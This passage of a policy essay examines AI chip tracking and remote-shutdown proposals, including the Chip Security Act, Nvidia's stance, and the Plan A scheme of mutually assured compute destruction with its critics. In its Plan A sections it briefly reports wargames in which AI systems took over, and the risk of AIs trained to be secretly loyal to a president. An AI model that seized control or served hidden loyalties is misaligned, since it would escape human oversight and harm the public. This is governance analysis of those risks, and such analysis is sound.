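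The difference matters because another part of the text lets the Secretary decide whether to require more later. Within two years of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to study possible improvements to the first tracking methods. The study would have to cover ways to stop people tampering with chips, and any other method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing their "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation". An operating licence is one way to prevent unauthorized use. After the study, the Secretary could require "enhanced" mechanisms on chips sent abroad.

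A chipmaker facing such a requirement could argue in court that Congress had singled out kill switches as unwanted. The government could answer that Congress had only declined to order them, and had left the decision to the Secretary. The chipmaker could also point out that the study must consider any loss of performance and any new security weakness, and that the Secretary must give priority to reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity. But the Act leaves the department's other export control powers untouched. The department already attaches conditions to export licenses, and might try to require a switch that way.

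The text also weakens the supporters' claims about privacy. CAIS Action Fund, writing about the 2025 version, says companies would keep the location data and tell the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But under the June 2026 text, the Secretary may verify the owner and location of any covered chip abroad, keep a record of where each one is and who is using it, and require companies to supply the information. The department would not have to keep such a record, which Rehman regrets because the record could later help verify an international treaty. If the department did keep one, the US government would have a partial compute registry covering other countries.

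In other respects, the June version is less strict with chipmakers than the one a House committee approved in March. Under the March text, the final rules had to make companies report any chip that the mechanism could not confirm was in a legal location, but under the June text the rules "may include" this requirement. Without it, the department might never learn which chips had stopped responding.

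The Act exempts chips inside the United States, so it would do little to help a president find or shut down a domestic rival's chips unless the rival kept them abroad.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. The full House had still not voted on it as a separate measure. Its supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By July, Senate negotiators planned to include it along with two other bills on chip exports to China, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office.

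The Senate's version eventually included all three. In November the Republican speaker of the House and the House Democratic leader said they favoured putting chip restrictions in the final bill, and lawmakers circulated revised wording. As of mid-November, the White House had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

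On 3 December the outcome was still open. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, gave up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. This is an interested party's guess and is not specific to the Chip Security Act. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace that the president would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military spending.

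Even if the Act passes, chip tracking will take time. If it became law on the last day of 2026 with the deadlines in the June text, the Commerce Department would have until late July 2027 to report on suitable methods and until the end of that year to require them. The study of improvements would be due by the end of 2028, and the department could impose enhanced mechanisms as late as 2030. The first version of the bill, from May 2025, would have required the basic mechanisms within 180 days.

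### Whether tracking leads to shutdown

Foster wants an off-switch as well as tracking. The licensing bill he plans to introduce in early 2027 would prevent an advanced chip from being used without a valid licence. He is not waiting to see whether tracking is enough, since on his timetable Congress would receive the bill months before the Commerce Department had to report on how to track chips.

His reasoning is that a location check reveals smuggling only after it has happened, as Ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת* noted in its account of Foster's interview. By then the chip may be in a Chinese data centre, where American police cannot collect it. The government can punish the seller and refuse future orders, but the chip will keep working, perhaps for years. Each confirmed case would strengthen the argument for a way to stop chips remotely, so a tracking system that worked well might create more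 demand for an off-switch than one that found nothing.

Tracking would also make an off-switch easier to build. A regulator that issues licences needs to know which chips exist and who has them, and each chip needs a reliable way to prove its identity. A location system would supply much of this. The regulator would still need a way to make chips halt, which a firmware licence like Petrie's might add to some existing chips.

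CAIS Action Fund replies that the software for a location check could not switch anything off, and that its owners would control it openly. It rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government encryption device with a built-in way for law enforcement to read messages, because a location check needs no new hardware and cannot read anyone's data. This is a good answer to the charge that the Chip Security Act is secretly a shutdown law, but it doesn't address the worry that a later law, or a later decision by the Secretary, would build on the location check.

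A better reply is that Foster plans a separate licensing bill, which he would not need if the existing bill already gave the government the control he wants. The licensing bill would have to win its own votes, and opponents could fight it openly while still supporting location checks. The 42 committee members who voted for tracking approved a bill that its supporters had presented as leaving chips' functions alone, and some may well refuse to go further.

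Even so, Fleet Intelligence shows how quickly a tool's purpose can change without a vote. Nvidia launched it to help customers look after their own chips, and within a year made it compulsory for some of them so that a government could audit them. None of this involved disabling a chip. But the customers required to run the software did not choose its new purpose, and they would have little say if Nvidia or the Commerce Department wanted it to do more.

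Supporters who want chips tracked but not switched off could ask Congress for a firmer clause. It could say that the Secretary "may not require" a mechanism able to disable or slow a chip, under this Act or any other export control power. This would turn the present disclaimer into a prohibition. A future Congress could still repeal it, but the Commerce Department could not require an off-switch on its own. The clause would also show which of the bill's supporters object to off-switches and which, like Foster, want them to come later.

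## The view that these controls should not be built

Some critics think no law could make an off-switch safe to build. A government could use the switch to keep itself in power, an intruder could use it to stop many chips at once, and foreign customers might refuse to buy chips that had one. These arguments come from different critics, most of whom accept some milder form of control.

### Power for whoever runs the controls

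The blogger thedavidsj makes the political argument in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*. The essay responds to people who want to slow AI development because they fear an existential catastrophe, and who see a short delay in AI's benefits as the downside. Thedavidsj objects that the harm depends on how governments impose the delay. Controlling the world's supply of compute would take severe measures, and because compute is very valuable, whoever ran the controls would hold great power. They might use it to create a permanent authoritarian society, which thedavidsj thinks could be worse than having no future at all.

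The essay describes this as especially dangerous during democratic backsliding, when leaders weaken the institutions that could restrain or remove them. It says strict controls probably create more risk than they prevent, but presents this as a personal judgement and does not estimate either risk.

The worry is harder to dismiss because hardware takes years to develop and deploy. By the estimates given earlier, off-switches begun now might not be widespread until the end of 2034, after two more US presidential elections. Their designers therefore can't know who will control them, and even if the present government has good intentions, those are not much of a safeguard.

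A treaty that let each country police its own chips would avoid giving a world authority control over them, but it would give every government that joined an off-switch for the chips used by its own companies and universities. A leader who wanted to stay in power would find a domestic off-switch the most useful kind.

Some supporters of hardware controls share part of this concern. O'Gara and colleagues accept that centralising power could increase the risk of government misuse, but they think designers can build in protections. They also doubt that anyone knows how much the controls would add to the digital surveillance governments already carry out. Their doubt is reasonable for monitoring but less persuasive for shutdown, because surveillance does not let an official stop a company's machines at short notice.

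### Why chips are unlike uranium

Supporters of strict controls often point out that governments restrict uranium and its enrichment, the process that makes it usable in reactors or bombs, without becoming dictatorships. According to thedavidsj, the comparison fails because uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can check that a country uses its uranium only for electricity, and nobody then has to watch what people do with the electricity. An AI chip is a general-purpose machine. The same cluster could train a dangerous model one week and do medical research the next, so an inspector has to learn something about the work to tell the two apart.

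The essay describes a months-long search for a technical method that would block only the most dangerous uses and leave nearly everyone else's work private. Its writer, who claims a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, concluded that there probably isn't one. This expert's conclusion deserves some weight, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that no method can exist.

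Some existing methods partly solve this problem. Ansari describes software that guesses what a cluster is doing from signs such as its power use and network traffic. In tests it recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But those tests assumed cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to disguise their work. And if it wrongly flagged, say, 5 per cent of harmless jobs, a cloud provider that ran 10,000 of them a day would have 500 to investigate. Even perfect software of this kind would show only that a customer was training a model, and most training is harmless.

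A rule based on size intrudes less. Cloud providers already record how much computing each customer buys, for billing. Ansari cites a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approached a legal threshold, without looking at their data or code. Such a rule would leave small users alone, which is close to what thedavidsj was looking for. It works as long as only very large jobs are dangerous. As better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a dangerous job, the authority would have to lower the threshold and examine more people's work.

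*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI chips together. It argues that the rules would burden an industry but hardly affect the public. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, much as makers and sellers of controlled medicines do. Phones and laptops would be exempt, and nobody could mistake them for AI chips, since a single H100 costs about $40,000. Linking ordinary devices together to get round the rules would be impractical, because by Plan A's estimate, training one leading model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world.

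The blog predicts that chip regulation will go from about average strictness among American industries to stricter than in 95 per cent of them. This is a guess, revised up from an initial estimate of 75 per cent.

Controls on data centres may eventually extend to devices in homes, though. One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that AI chips are modified versions of consumer products, whereas uranium enrichment is clearly separate from anything consumers do. Plan A partly concedes this. If production of consumer devices were on course to reach about twice its current level, governments might have to cap it or have manufacturers redesign the devices so that they could not train AI. At present growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

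The blog is more convincing on registration and inspection, since many industries register and admit inspectors without making their customers less free. But Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips at any time. A factory inspector, by contrast, can usually close only one factory, and the owner can appeal. The blog also admits that a less idealistic government could enact the parts of the plan that concentrate power and drop the parts that spread it, which is close to what thedavidsj fears.

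Astral Codex Ten also accuses critics of inconsistency. In January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to run bank-style identity checks on their customers, to show that those customers checked their own, and to certify how well they guarded the chips. According to the blog, none of the people who called Plan A a threat to freedom seemed to object. However, thedavidsj accepts some export controls and customer checks and objects to the severity of the plan, so silence about the January rules would not be inconsistent. A location check on exported chips looks closer to the rules thedavidsj accepts than to the worldwide regime the essay opposes, provided that officials use the results only to enforce export law.

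### A target for attackers

The security argument is that a mechanism able to stop every chip will attract anyone who wants to do so, and it applies even if governments have good intentions. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025) calls such mechanisms "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Good security relies on several layers of protection so that no single failure can bring a system down, and a kill switch creates a single point of failure.

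Nvidia cites two precedents. The first is Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws that researchers found in widely used computer processors. Governments and companies worked together to remove the danger, and nobody suggested keeping the flaws for official use. The second is the Clipper Chip, which had built-in government access. CAIS Action Fund took care to distinguish that access from location checks. Nvidia notes that researchers found fundamental weaknesses in the Clipper system, and that users lost confidence simply because the government had access.

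The statement also lists important uses of Nvidia's processors, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic management. Some of these processors are not data-centre chips, so a rule confined to AI chips might not affect them. But hospitals and transport operators may still depend on AI services that run in data centres, which a mass shutdown would disrupt.

The damage an intruder could do depends on the kind of switch. If chips obey stop commands, someone who steals the signing key can stop every chip that can receive a message. Someone who steals a licensing key could issue licences to chips that the authority had cut off, but could not stop other chips while the authority kept renewing theirs. To cause a mass shutdown, an attacker would have to keep the licensing office out of action until the stored licences ran out. If licences lasted a week, the staff would have some days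 to recover, but if they lasted only a few hours, as the midnight order would require, there would be almost no time. The short licences needed for an emergency shutdown would therefore also make it easier to cause a shutdown by accident or malice.

Thieves already have a reason to steal the signing key for Nvidia's ordinary updates. But Nvidia says it supplies patches with the user's knowledge and consent, so a suspicious owner can refuse one. An off-switch would be useless for enforcement if the owner could refuse it in the same way.

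In its statement, Nvidia accepts tracking features like "find my phone" because the user chooses and controls them, but objects to hard-wired controls that the user cannot change. Fleet Intelligence, as Nvidia first described it, met this standard. Customers would decide whether to install it, and it would only read data from the chips, not change how they worked. Nvidia also planned to publish the code that customers installed so that they could inspect it.

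Nvidia's new rules, however, will require some foreign cloud providers to accept tracking. For these customers, Nvidia has dropped its principle that tracking should be voluntary, but it still opposes remote shutdown. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* called the company's new openness to export limits a notable shift. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that Nvidia had not disclosed any penalty for refusing the checks.

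Hoefer also opposes location tracking on security grounds. He argues that beacons, satellite positioning or a feature that made chips "call home" could reveal the location of sensitive machines. A timing check needs no beacon or satellite receiver, and it gives only a rough position. Security specialists cited in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* thought that engineers could build location checks without weakening the chips or exposing customers' secrets. The central record of results would be a more attractive target than any single reply, and O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might use reporting systems to reach sensitive information. Such a leak would be serious, but it would not disable the chips.

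Instead of tracking, Hoefer recommends vetting customers better, supervising resellers more closely and monitoring cloud services more. Governments and companies already do some of this, with mixed results. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that American AI chips were being diverted to China. According to a congressman quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Huang acknowledged under oath in December 2026 that some had been, although he did not specifically say they were Nvidia's.

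### Buyers who do not trust the switch

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, argued in 2024 that other countries, including close allies, would be as unhappy about an American switch on their computing clusters as Americans would be if another country sold them machines it could turn off. *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* responded to proposals from RAND and another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, for chips that would need periodic licences. American officials were already alarmed about the Chinese-owned app TikTok and about Chinese drones, and they worried that China might remotely disable cars on American roads or cranes in American ports.

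Castro gave the example of an Indian company that buys 10,000 chips and resells them to a Chinese firm. The United States could then make the chips useless by refusing further licences. The scheme is meant to allow this, but an honest Indian company would know that Washington could do the same to it over an unrelated dispute. He added that the switch would make the chips more expensive without giving customers anything they wanted, and that the lost sales would help American chipmakers' foreign competitors.

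China reacted before anyone had built such a switch. In July 2025 the United States let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, an AI chip it had blocked. CTV News reported that about two weeks later China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks". According to TRT World, the regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature tracking and remote shutdown technology. Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone a way to access or control them remotely. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty in Chinese law. The regulator published no technical evidence with its accusation.

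The accusation could cause trouble even if it was false. A buyer can test whether a chip works, but would find it very hard to prove that it contains no hidden switch. The seller's denials are also less convincing when American politicians publicly discuss adding one.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow exports of the more powerful H200, but analysts immediately doubted that Beijing would let companies buy it. In August 2026 Nvidia disclosed that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). By then Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres had fallen close to zero.

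China had reasons to discourage purchases of Nvidia's chips apart from any fear of an off-switch. The United States had banned the company's best chips from China for years, and China was trying to replace American chips with its own. Huang defends sales to China by arguing that they make Chinese buyers dependent on American technology, which is a good reason for Beijing to discourage them whether or not the chips have a switch. The episode shows that talk of tracking and shutdown can give a government a reason, or at least an excuse, to distrust a supplier, but it is weak evidence about whether Germany or Japan would do the same.

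Other countries' choices would depend partly on what else they could buy. A country that dislikes an American off-switch may still accept it while Nvidia dominates the market, then change suppliers as soon as a rival's chips are good enough. Early sales could therefore stay strong even if the controls would eventually drive buyers away.

Of the three arguments, this one counts most clearly against location checks. The Chinese regulator complained about tracking as well as shutdown, and a foreign ministry or intelligence service might reasonably object to an American company knowing where its chips are. Castro objected mainly to licences. He thought a different RAND proposal, to limit how many chips a buyer could link together, was much narrower and "significantly less controversial". The factory could set such a limit once, and nobody in Washington would have to approve the chip's continued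 use.

If foreign buyers did stop buying American chips, the holder of an American key could shut down a smaller share of the world's compute. That would make a worldwide monopoly harder to achieve, but it would do little to protect American companies, because they would find it much harder than foreign buyers to avoid a switch that the US government required.

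## The view that shared control of chips would prevent a monopoly

Like thedavidsj, Daniel Kokotajlo fears that a small group could use AI to rule everyone else, but he thinks this is most likely if governments don't intervene in the AI race. His team at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), the proposal for joint American and Chinese chip regulation that Astral Codex Ten defends. It is a year-by-year story of what the group thinks governments should do, in which the United States and China each gain the power to stop the other's AI chips.

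### Why a race might have only one winner

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. Once AI systems can do all the research needed to build better AI, each generation could quickly produce the next, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate this research by the end of 2028.

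Today, a company six months behind the leader has a somewhat worse product. Kokotajlo argues that during an intelligence explosion, the same gap could separate superintelligence from something far weaker. The leader might then be able to destroy its competitors, and would have a pressing reason to do so before they caught up. Inside the winning country, the president and the head of the company might fight over control of the AIs.

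Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed some of the plan's text, describes a less dramatic route. One company might come to dominate the AI market as Google dominates web search. Its AIs would do the world's work, and the company would collect the money employers now pay in wages. Its government might then gradually merge with the company or seize it, or the company might overthrow the government.

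This argument depends on AI becoming extremely powerful and improving very fast. The writer Timothy B. Lee, quoted in the survey of responses *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, finds the plan implausible and doubts that superintelligence would make anyone nearly all-powerful. If he is right, ordinary competition may be enough to prevent a monopoly, and the plan would create powerful shutdown switches for little benefit. The survey itself expects superintelligence soon, but agrees that anyone who does not should oppose the plan.

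Kokotajlo's group has also run about 100 exercises in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Most end with superintelligent AI and a struggle for control of it. About ten assumed that the United States and China had informally agreed to something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. This is weak evidence, because the organisers designed the plan and the players could take its hardest step for granted. Two governments that share control of AI can stop each other, but they can also make a bargain at everyone else's expense. In one game Kokotajlo recalled, the AIs did what people wanted, but the US president became a dictator and agreed with China's leader to divide the world between them.

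### What the two governments would do

Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how the deal would begin. Because so few companies design and make AI chips, the two governments could order them to supply only licensed customers, and both could send inspectors to the factories. They would trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity. All the chips would then go to licensed data centres, which the other country could inspect.

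The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A government that hid the other 1.5 per cent and used them to develop dangerous AI would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The plan is therefore to solve the main safety problems before such a project could catch up.

Data centres that train AI would have to publish what they were doing, including their training methods and the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed to run. Data centres that only serve customers would keep their work private. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready. 80,000 Hours estimates that the first equipment would cost several billion dollars and add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

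Existing companies would keep training and selling AI, up to a capability limit that the two governments would raise together. Each government would regulate its own companies. Kokotajlo is frustrated by critics who think the plan creates a single global regulator.

In Kokotajlo's account, the plan would spread power mainly by slowing progress and publishing research, with little role for switching off chips. Slower progress would keep a small lead from becoming an overwhelming one, and published research would let other companies catch up. Publication would also make it harder to train an AI to be secretly loyal to a president, or to nudge users towards a company's favourite candidate. Kokotajlo compares publication to the list of ingredients on food, which lets shoppers check a manufacturer's claim that a product is healthy.

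He does not think this is enough to stop a president who wants to be a dictator. For the United States, he suggests having the Supreme Court or a congressional committee oversee the president's AI decisions. He also recalled an exercise in which the players limited compute but did not make anyone publish research. After a few years they had learned little about making AI safe, a new administration removed the limits, and AI systems took over. Something similar happened about twice. A government that kept the chip controls but dropped the publication rules, as Alexander admits one might, would therefore lose much of the plan's intended protection.

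### A switch in the rival's hands

While the deal held, the world would keep building data centres. If the deal then collapsed, both countries could race to superintelligence with far more compute than they had at the start. Kokotajlo wants them to be able to destroy whatever compute they built under the deal, so that they return to roughly the amount they started with. The plan includes two ways to do this.

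The technical method uses continue messages, which are signed messages that a chip must keep receiving to go on working. China would send them to American chips and the United States would send them to Chinese ones, so each country would hold the signing key for the other's operating licences. Alexander notes that the technology might not be ready in time, in which case the two countries would start with cruder switches.

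The physical way is to build data centres where the rival can easily reach them. The United States might put its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China might put its new ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could send troops to take over the other's machines. Kokotajlo presumes that the staff would destroy the chips before the troops could take them. He thinks sending troops would be much less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres just outside Washington.

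Plan A calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed a related idea, mutual assured AI malfunction, in which rivals would sabotage any state that tried to dominate AI. Under Plan A, each country would deliberately make itself easy to stop.

The technical method alone allows only denial, but combining the two methods could allow seizure. If Chinese troops captured American data centres in Mongolia before the staff destroyed them, China would have working chips that needed only its own continue messages. The United States could prevent this by keeping the ability to shut down the chips itself, and Alexander describes chips that either country could halt. But then the US government could also switch off American companies' chips, which is the domestic power that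 worries thedavidsj.

The host countries would gain power too, since they could destroy the machines on their soil. Kokotajlo thinks they might ask for part ownership, or the right to see what the data centres were doing. One sceptic quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if China had chosen Canada because the United States could easily attack the data centres there. Kokotajlo replies that if Canada refuses, another country will probably agree.

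### Ten companies in 2035

According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan's forecast for 2035 is about ten AI companies, in three to six countries, that each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. Elsewhere in the post, Alexander writes of 10 to 15 companies in three to five countries, all with about equally good AI, and contrasts this with a race among roughly three big companies in each of one or two countries.

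These figures describe what might happen if governments carried out the plan. The paper that proposes it puts the chance that they will do so, or do something similar, at 5 to 20 per cent.

Even if the forecast came true, the ten companies would not be independent centres of power, because they would all work under the same limit on AI's abilities and many would depend on chips that a foreign government could shut down. Kokotajlo expects most major countries to join a body called the Consortium, but the plan leaves open how much influence each would have. Alexander describes the other members as observers who do not quite have a vote. The plan could therefore prevent a monopoly on AI products and still leave two governments in control of the chips.

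### The comparison with controlled medicines

Alexander defends the chip rules mainly by comparing them to American rules on controlled medicines. One of his examples is Xanax, an addictive anxiety drug. Pharmacies register, accept inspections and record each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can read, yet a 30-day supply costs about $14.

He admits that the rules are a nuisance. Doctors fill in extra forms and argue with pharmacists, patients miss prescriptions because of mistakes, and severe shortages occasionally occur. But the rules barely affect anyone who does not make, sell or use the drugs, and nobody thinks they have turned the country into a dictatorship. He argues that chips should be easier to regulate because they come from fewer factories with bigger owners. He guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount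 of computing power falls by about 30 per cent a year.

However, the medicine rules have nothing like a continue message. Once a patient has taken Xanax home, no official in Washington or Beijing can stop it working. The shortages were also unintended, and a similar mistake with continue messages would shut down data centres that were already running.

Alexander also thinks critics who reject the plan should propose another way to stop a few technology companies from gaining enormous power. He doubts that any alternative would avoid drawbacks and regulation.

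### Settling disputes

One critic objects that the plan is incomplete. It explains in detail how each country would see what the other was doing and could wreck the other's data centres, but it has no procedure for deciding which kinds of AI training to allow. In the story, the two governments argue, bargain and threaten each other, and countries with more bargaining power have more influence. The critic contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, which was designed to settle disputes by agreed rules rather than simply by power. A leader asked to put the national economy at a rival's mercy would want to know what would happen before anyone used the switch.

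Kokotajlo replies that his team deliberately left this open and that he would welcome a better procedure. He thinks publication and the threat of destruction would still be a large improvement on the present race. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined a Chinese company working on AI that learns continuously on the job, which might undo existing safety methods. The public would learn of this from the published records. If the Chinese regulator refused to stop the work, the United States could impose tariffs or disinvite China from the Olympics, and would destroy the data centres only if it was truly terrified.

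Two governments could not settle a dispute over a shutdown by majority vote, and neither is likely to give a third country the deciding vote. But each could promise to explain its complaint and let the other side's experts answer it before withholding any continue messages. That would make a hasty or dishonest shutdown harder, but it would also take time, and there might be very little if an intelligence explosion had already begun.

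### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson doubts that a government would use the switch. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects to be attacked in return. Under Plan A, the same fear would protect the country that broke the deal. If the United States secretly started an intelligence explosion, China would keep its own data centres if it did nothing, but would expect to lose them in return if it destroyed the American ones.

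The rival would have to destroy the cheating country's chip factories and robots as well as its data centres, because the country could otherwise soon build more data centres. By then, all of these might make up most of the economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to relax export controls on its chips, and companies would fight much harder to prevent destruction on this scale.

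Destroying the compute would also leave China further behind. Under the plan, each country stores as much compute as it had before the deal, out of its rival's reach. Davidson compares the countries' shares of world compute in 2040 with their shares of the stored compute.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world | US compute for each unit in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040, while the deal holds | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1.75 |
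| Stored compute only | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 |

After the destruction, the United States would have ten times as much compute as China, up from roughly twice as much by Davidson's rounding. Total compute would also collapse, since the plan expects it to grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. For example, if the world had 100 units when the deal began and a million in 2040, destruction would cut the United States from 350,000 units to 80 and China from 200,000 to 8.

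A mechanism meant to prevent a monopoly would thus leave one country with 80 per cent of the remaining compute. Kokotajlo would answer that this only restores the balance from before the deal. China would also be stronger than its 8 per cent share alone would make it, because it would keep the methods it had learned from published American research. Davidson sees China's strength as a separate worry, because he thinks a Chinese victory in a renewed race would probably lead to a single global dictator.

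The table also assumes that other countries lose their new compute. If the United States and China destroyed only each other's new compute, the rest of the world would, in the illustration, still have 450,000 units and would dominate both. Davidson also asks where Europe would put its data centres. If some were within American reach and others within Chinese reach, the United States could not stop Europe without China's help.

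Any response would also have to be fast. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. With 100 times more compute, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about 15 days. With 10,000 times more, it would take about 14 hours, so a government that spent a weekend deciding what to do could be too late.

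Kokotajlo accepts that the cost would be enormous, and says it should be, because otherwise governments would destroy compute over minor quarrels. He reasons that if other countries let the United States go ahead, they must have decided that the danger was tolerable. The world would also have had several more years to prepare than without the deal. But a government might hold back because it could not face the economic damage, even if it thought the danger was serious, so its inaction would be weak evidence that the risk was tolerable.

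Davidson suggests making the threat believable by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without human approval. That would remove human hesitation, but a false alarm could ruin both economies, and anyone who could secretly alter the system would control the strikes.

Davidson also suggests banning new data centres and chip factories at first and letting AI improve slowly through better software. There would then be far less compute to destroy if the deal failed. Kokotajlo called this a very reasonable alternative, but he prefers his own version because an algorithm, unlike a data centre, can't be destroyed once it exists, and because some safety methods may need a lot of extra compute. Davidson is not sure which is safer, but he would start with software because governments could add data centres later and would be very reluctant to destroy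 them once built.

### Using the switch for other purposes

A government might refuse to use the switch against dangerous AI but use it to gain some other advantage. The critic who complained about the missing procedure imagines that China's economy depends less on AI chips than America's does. Destroying both countries' compute would then hurt the United States more, so China might do it to get ahead. Chinese leaders might worry about an unstable American president with the power to stop their data centres. By Davidson's figures, the United States would gain a much larger lead in compute if both sides destroyed what they had built, which could be another motive.

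It could also be difficult to tell a real alarm from an excuse. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether a training run was dangerous, so a government that wanted to stop its rival's chips for commercial reasons could probably find a scientist who was sincerely worried about what the rival was training.

Kokotajlo argues that no sensible government would disable a rival's chips over a tariff, because it would lose its own data centres. This argument works well for physical destruction but less well for continue messages, which China could withhold from one American company for an afternoon. The chips would start again afterwards, and the United States might not want to risk both economies by retaliating in full. Short interruptions could therefore become an ordinary bargaining tool. Designers could prevent them by making any missed message disable the chip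 permanently, but then a broken cable or a clerical error could destroy a data centre.

### Halting development altogether

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. They have written the full text of an international agreement that would govern the use of that power and prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it could be done safely. They acknowledge that the agreement would give up America's technological lead, might expose secrets during inspections and could create openings for authoritarian rule, a risk they think is greater in the present AI race.

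MIRI's Nate Soares, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, called Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen, but doubted it would work as written. He thought its main value might be producing evidence that persuades leaders to halt development.

Kokotajlo concedes that a full halt might be the only option better than Plan A at preventing a concentration of power, but he objects that it might not last. *Introducing Plan A* gives two examples of such agreements failing: the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lapsed in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A halt would leave less to argue about than Plan A's rising limit, because any attempt to build superintelligence would break the agreement. But the governments enforcing a halt would need power over the world's chips for as long as it lasted, which could be decades.

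## The view that the danger depends on the design

Some designers of chip controls also warn that governments could abuse these controls. Petrie and colleagues, who proposed the rule-enforcing FlexHEG device, acknowledged that a worldwide regime for controlling compute "would have significant potential for abuse". They still wanted to develop the technology because they thought major states would impose some kind of oversight anyway if they came to see AI as being as dangerous as nuclear weapons. They argued that well-designed chips could make this oversight less intrusive and harder for one country to dominate.

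These researchers think the danger depends mainly on who can change the rules that control a chip and how much of its owner's work those rules can affect. Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which controls would be desirable, but they stressed that small design details could determine whether a control did more good than harm.

### The guardrails proposed in 2024

Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer devices, chips not meant for AI, and small-scale AI work. That covers nearly all chips, since by their estimate data-centre AI chips were about one in 400,000 of those produced in 2022. They cited a US plan to check the identity of foreign customers who bought enough compute for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would have cost at least $100 million at the cloud prices of early 2024. Where regulators need information, they think chips should reveal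 as little as possible, perhaps only whether the owner complied.

They would also reserve compute controls for harms that a government cannot deal with afterwards. Normally a company that causes damage pays a fine or compensation, but no company could pay for a catastrophe. They want officials to review the thresholds and the list of controlled chips at least once a year, because both quickly go out of date. They also want the law to limit which controls a regulator may use, what information it may demand and whom it may regulate. Courts, internal inspectors and whistle-blowers would help enforce those limits.

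They set a higher bar for disabling chips remotely, which they thought might be justified only if the expected harm from AI was extremely high. Such a mechanism would invite abuse and intrusion, and it could stop computers that people's safety depended on. Even in extreme cases, they would confine it to particular kinds of AI development where stopping quickly mattered. The official's order to stop 20,000 chips by midnight might meet this test if the company were about to finish training a model that could design a pandemic virus, but not if it had merely failed to file a report, which a court could handle in the ordinary way.

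Most of these guardrails are advice to lawmakers, and a chip cannot check whether anyone has followed them. If a president called a rival's ordinary training run an extreme danger, the signing key would still work. Hardware designers have therefore looked for ways to limit what the key can do.

### Fixed rules and discretionary ones

If the factory builds the same limit on cluster size into every chip, nobody can later tighten it for one buyer. Petrie and colleagues use the term "discretionary mechanism" for an operating licence, which an authority can refuse to one company and grant to its competitors. They note that uniform rules make it much harder to exert arbitrary power over a particular user.

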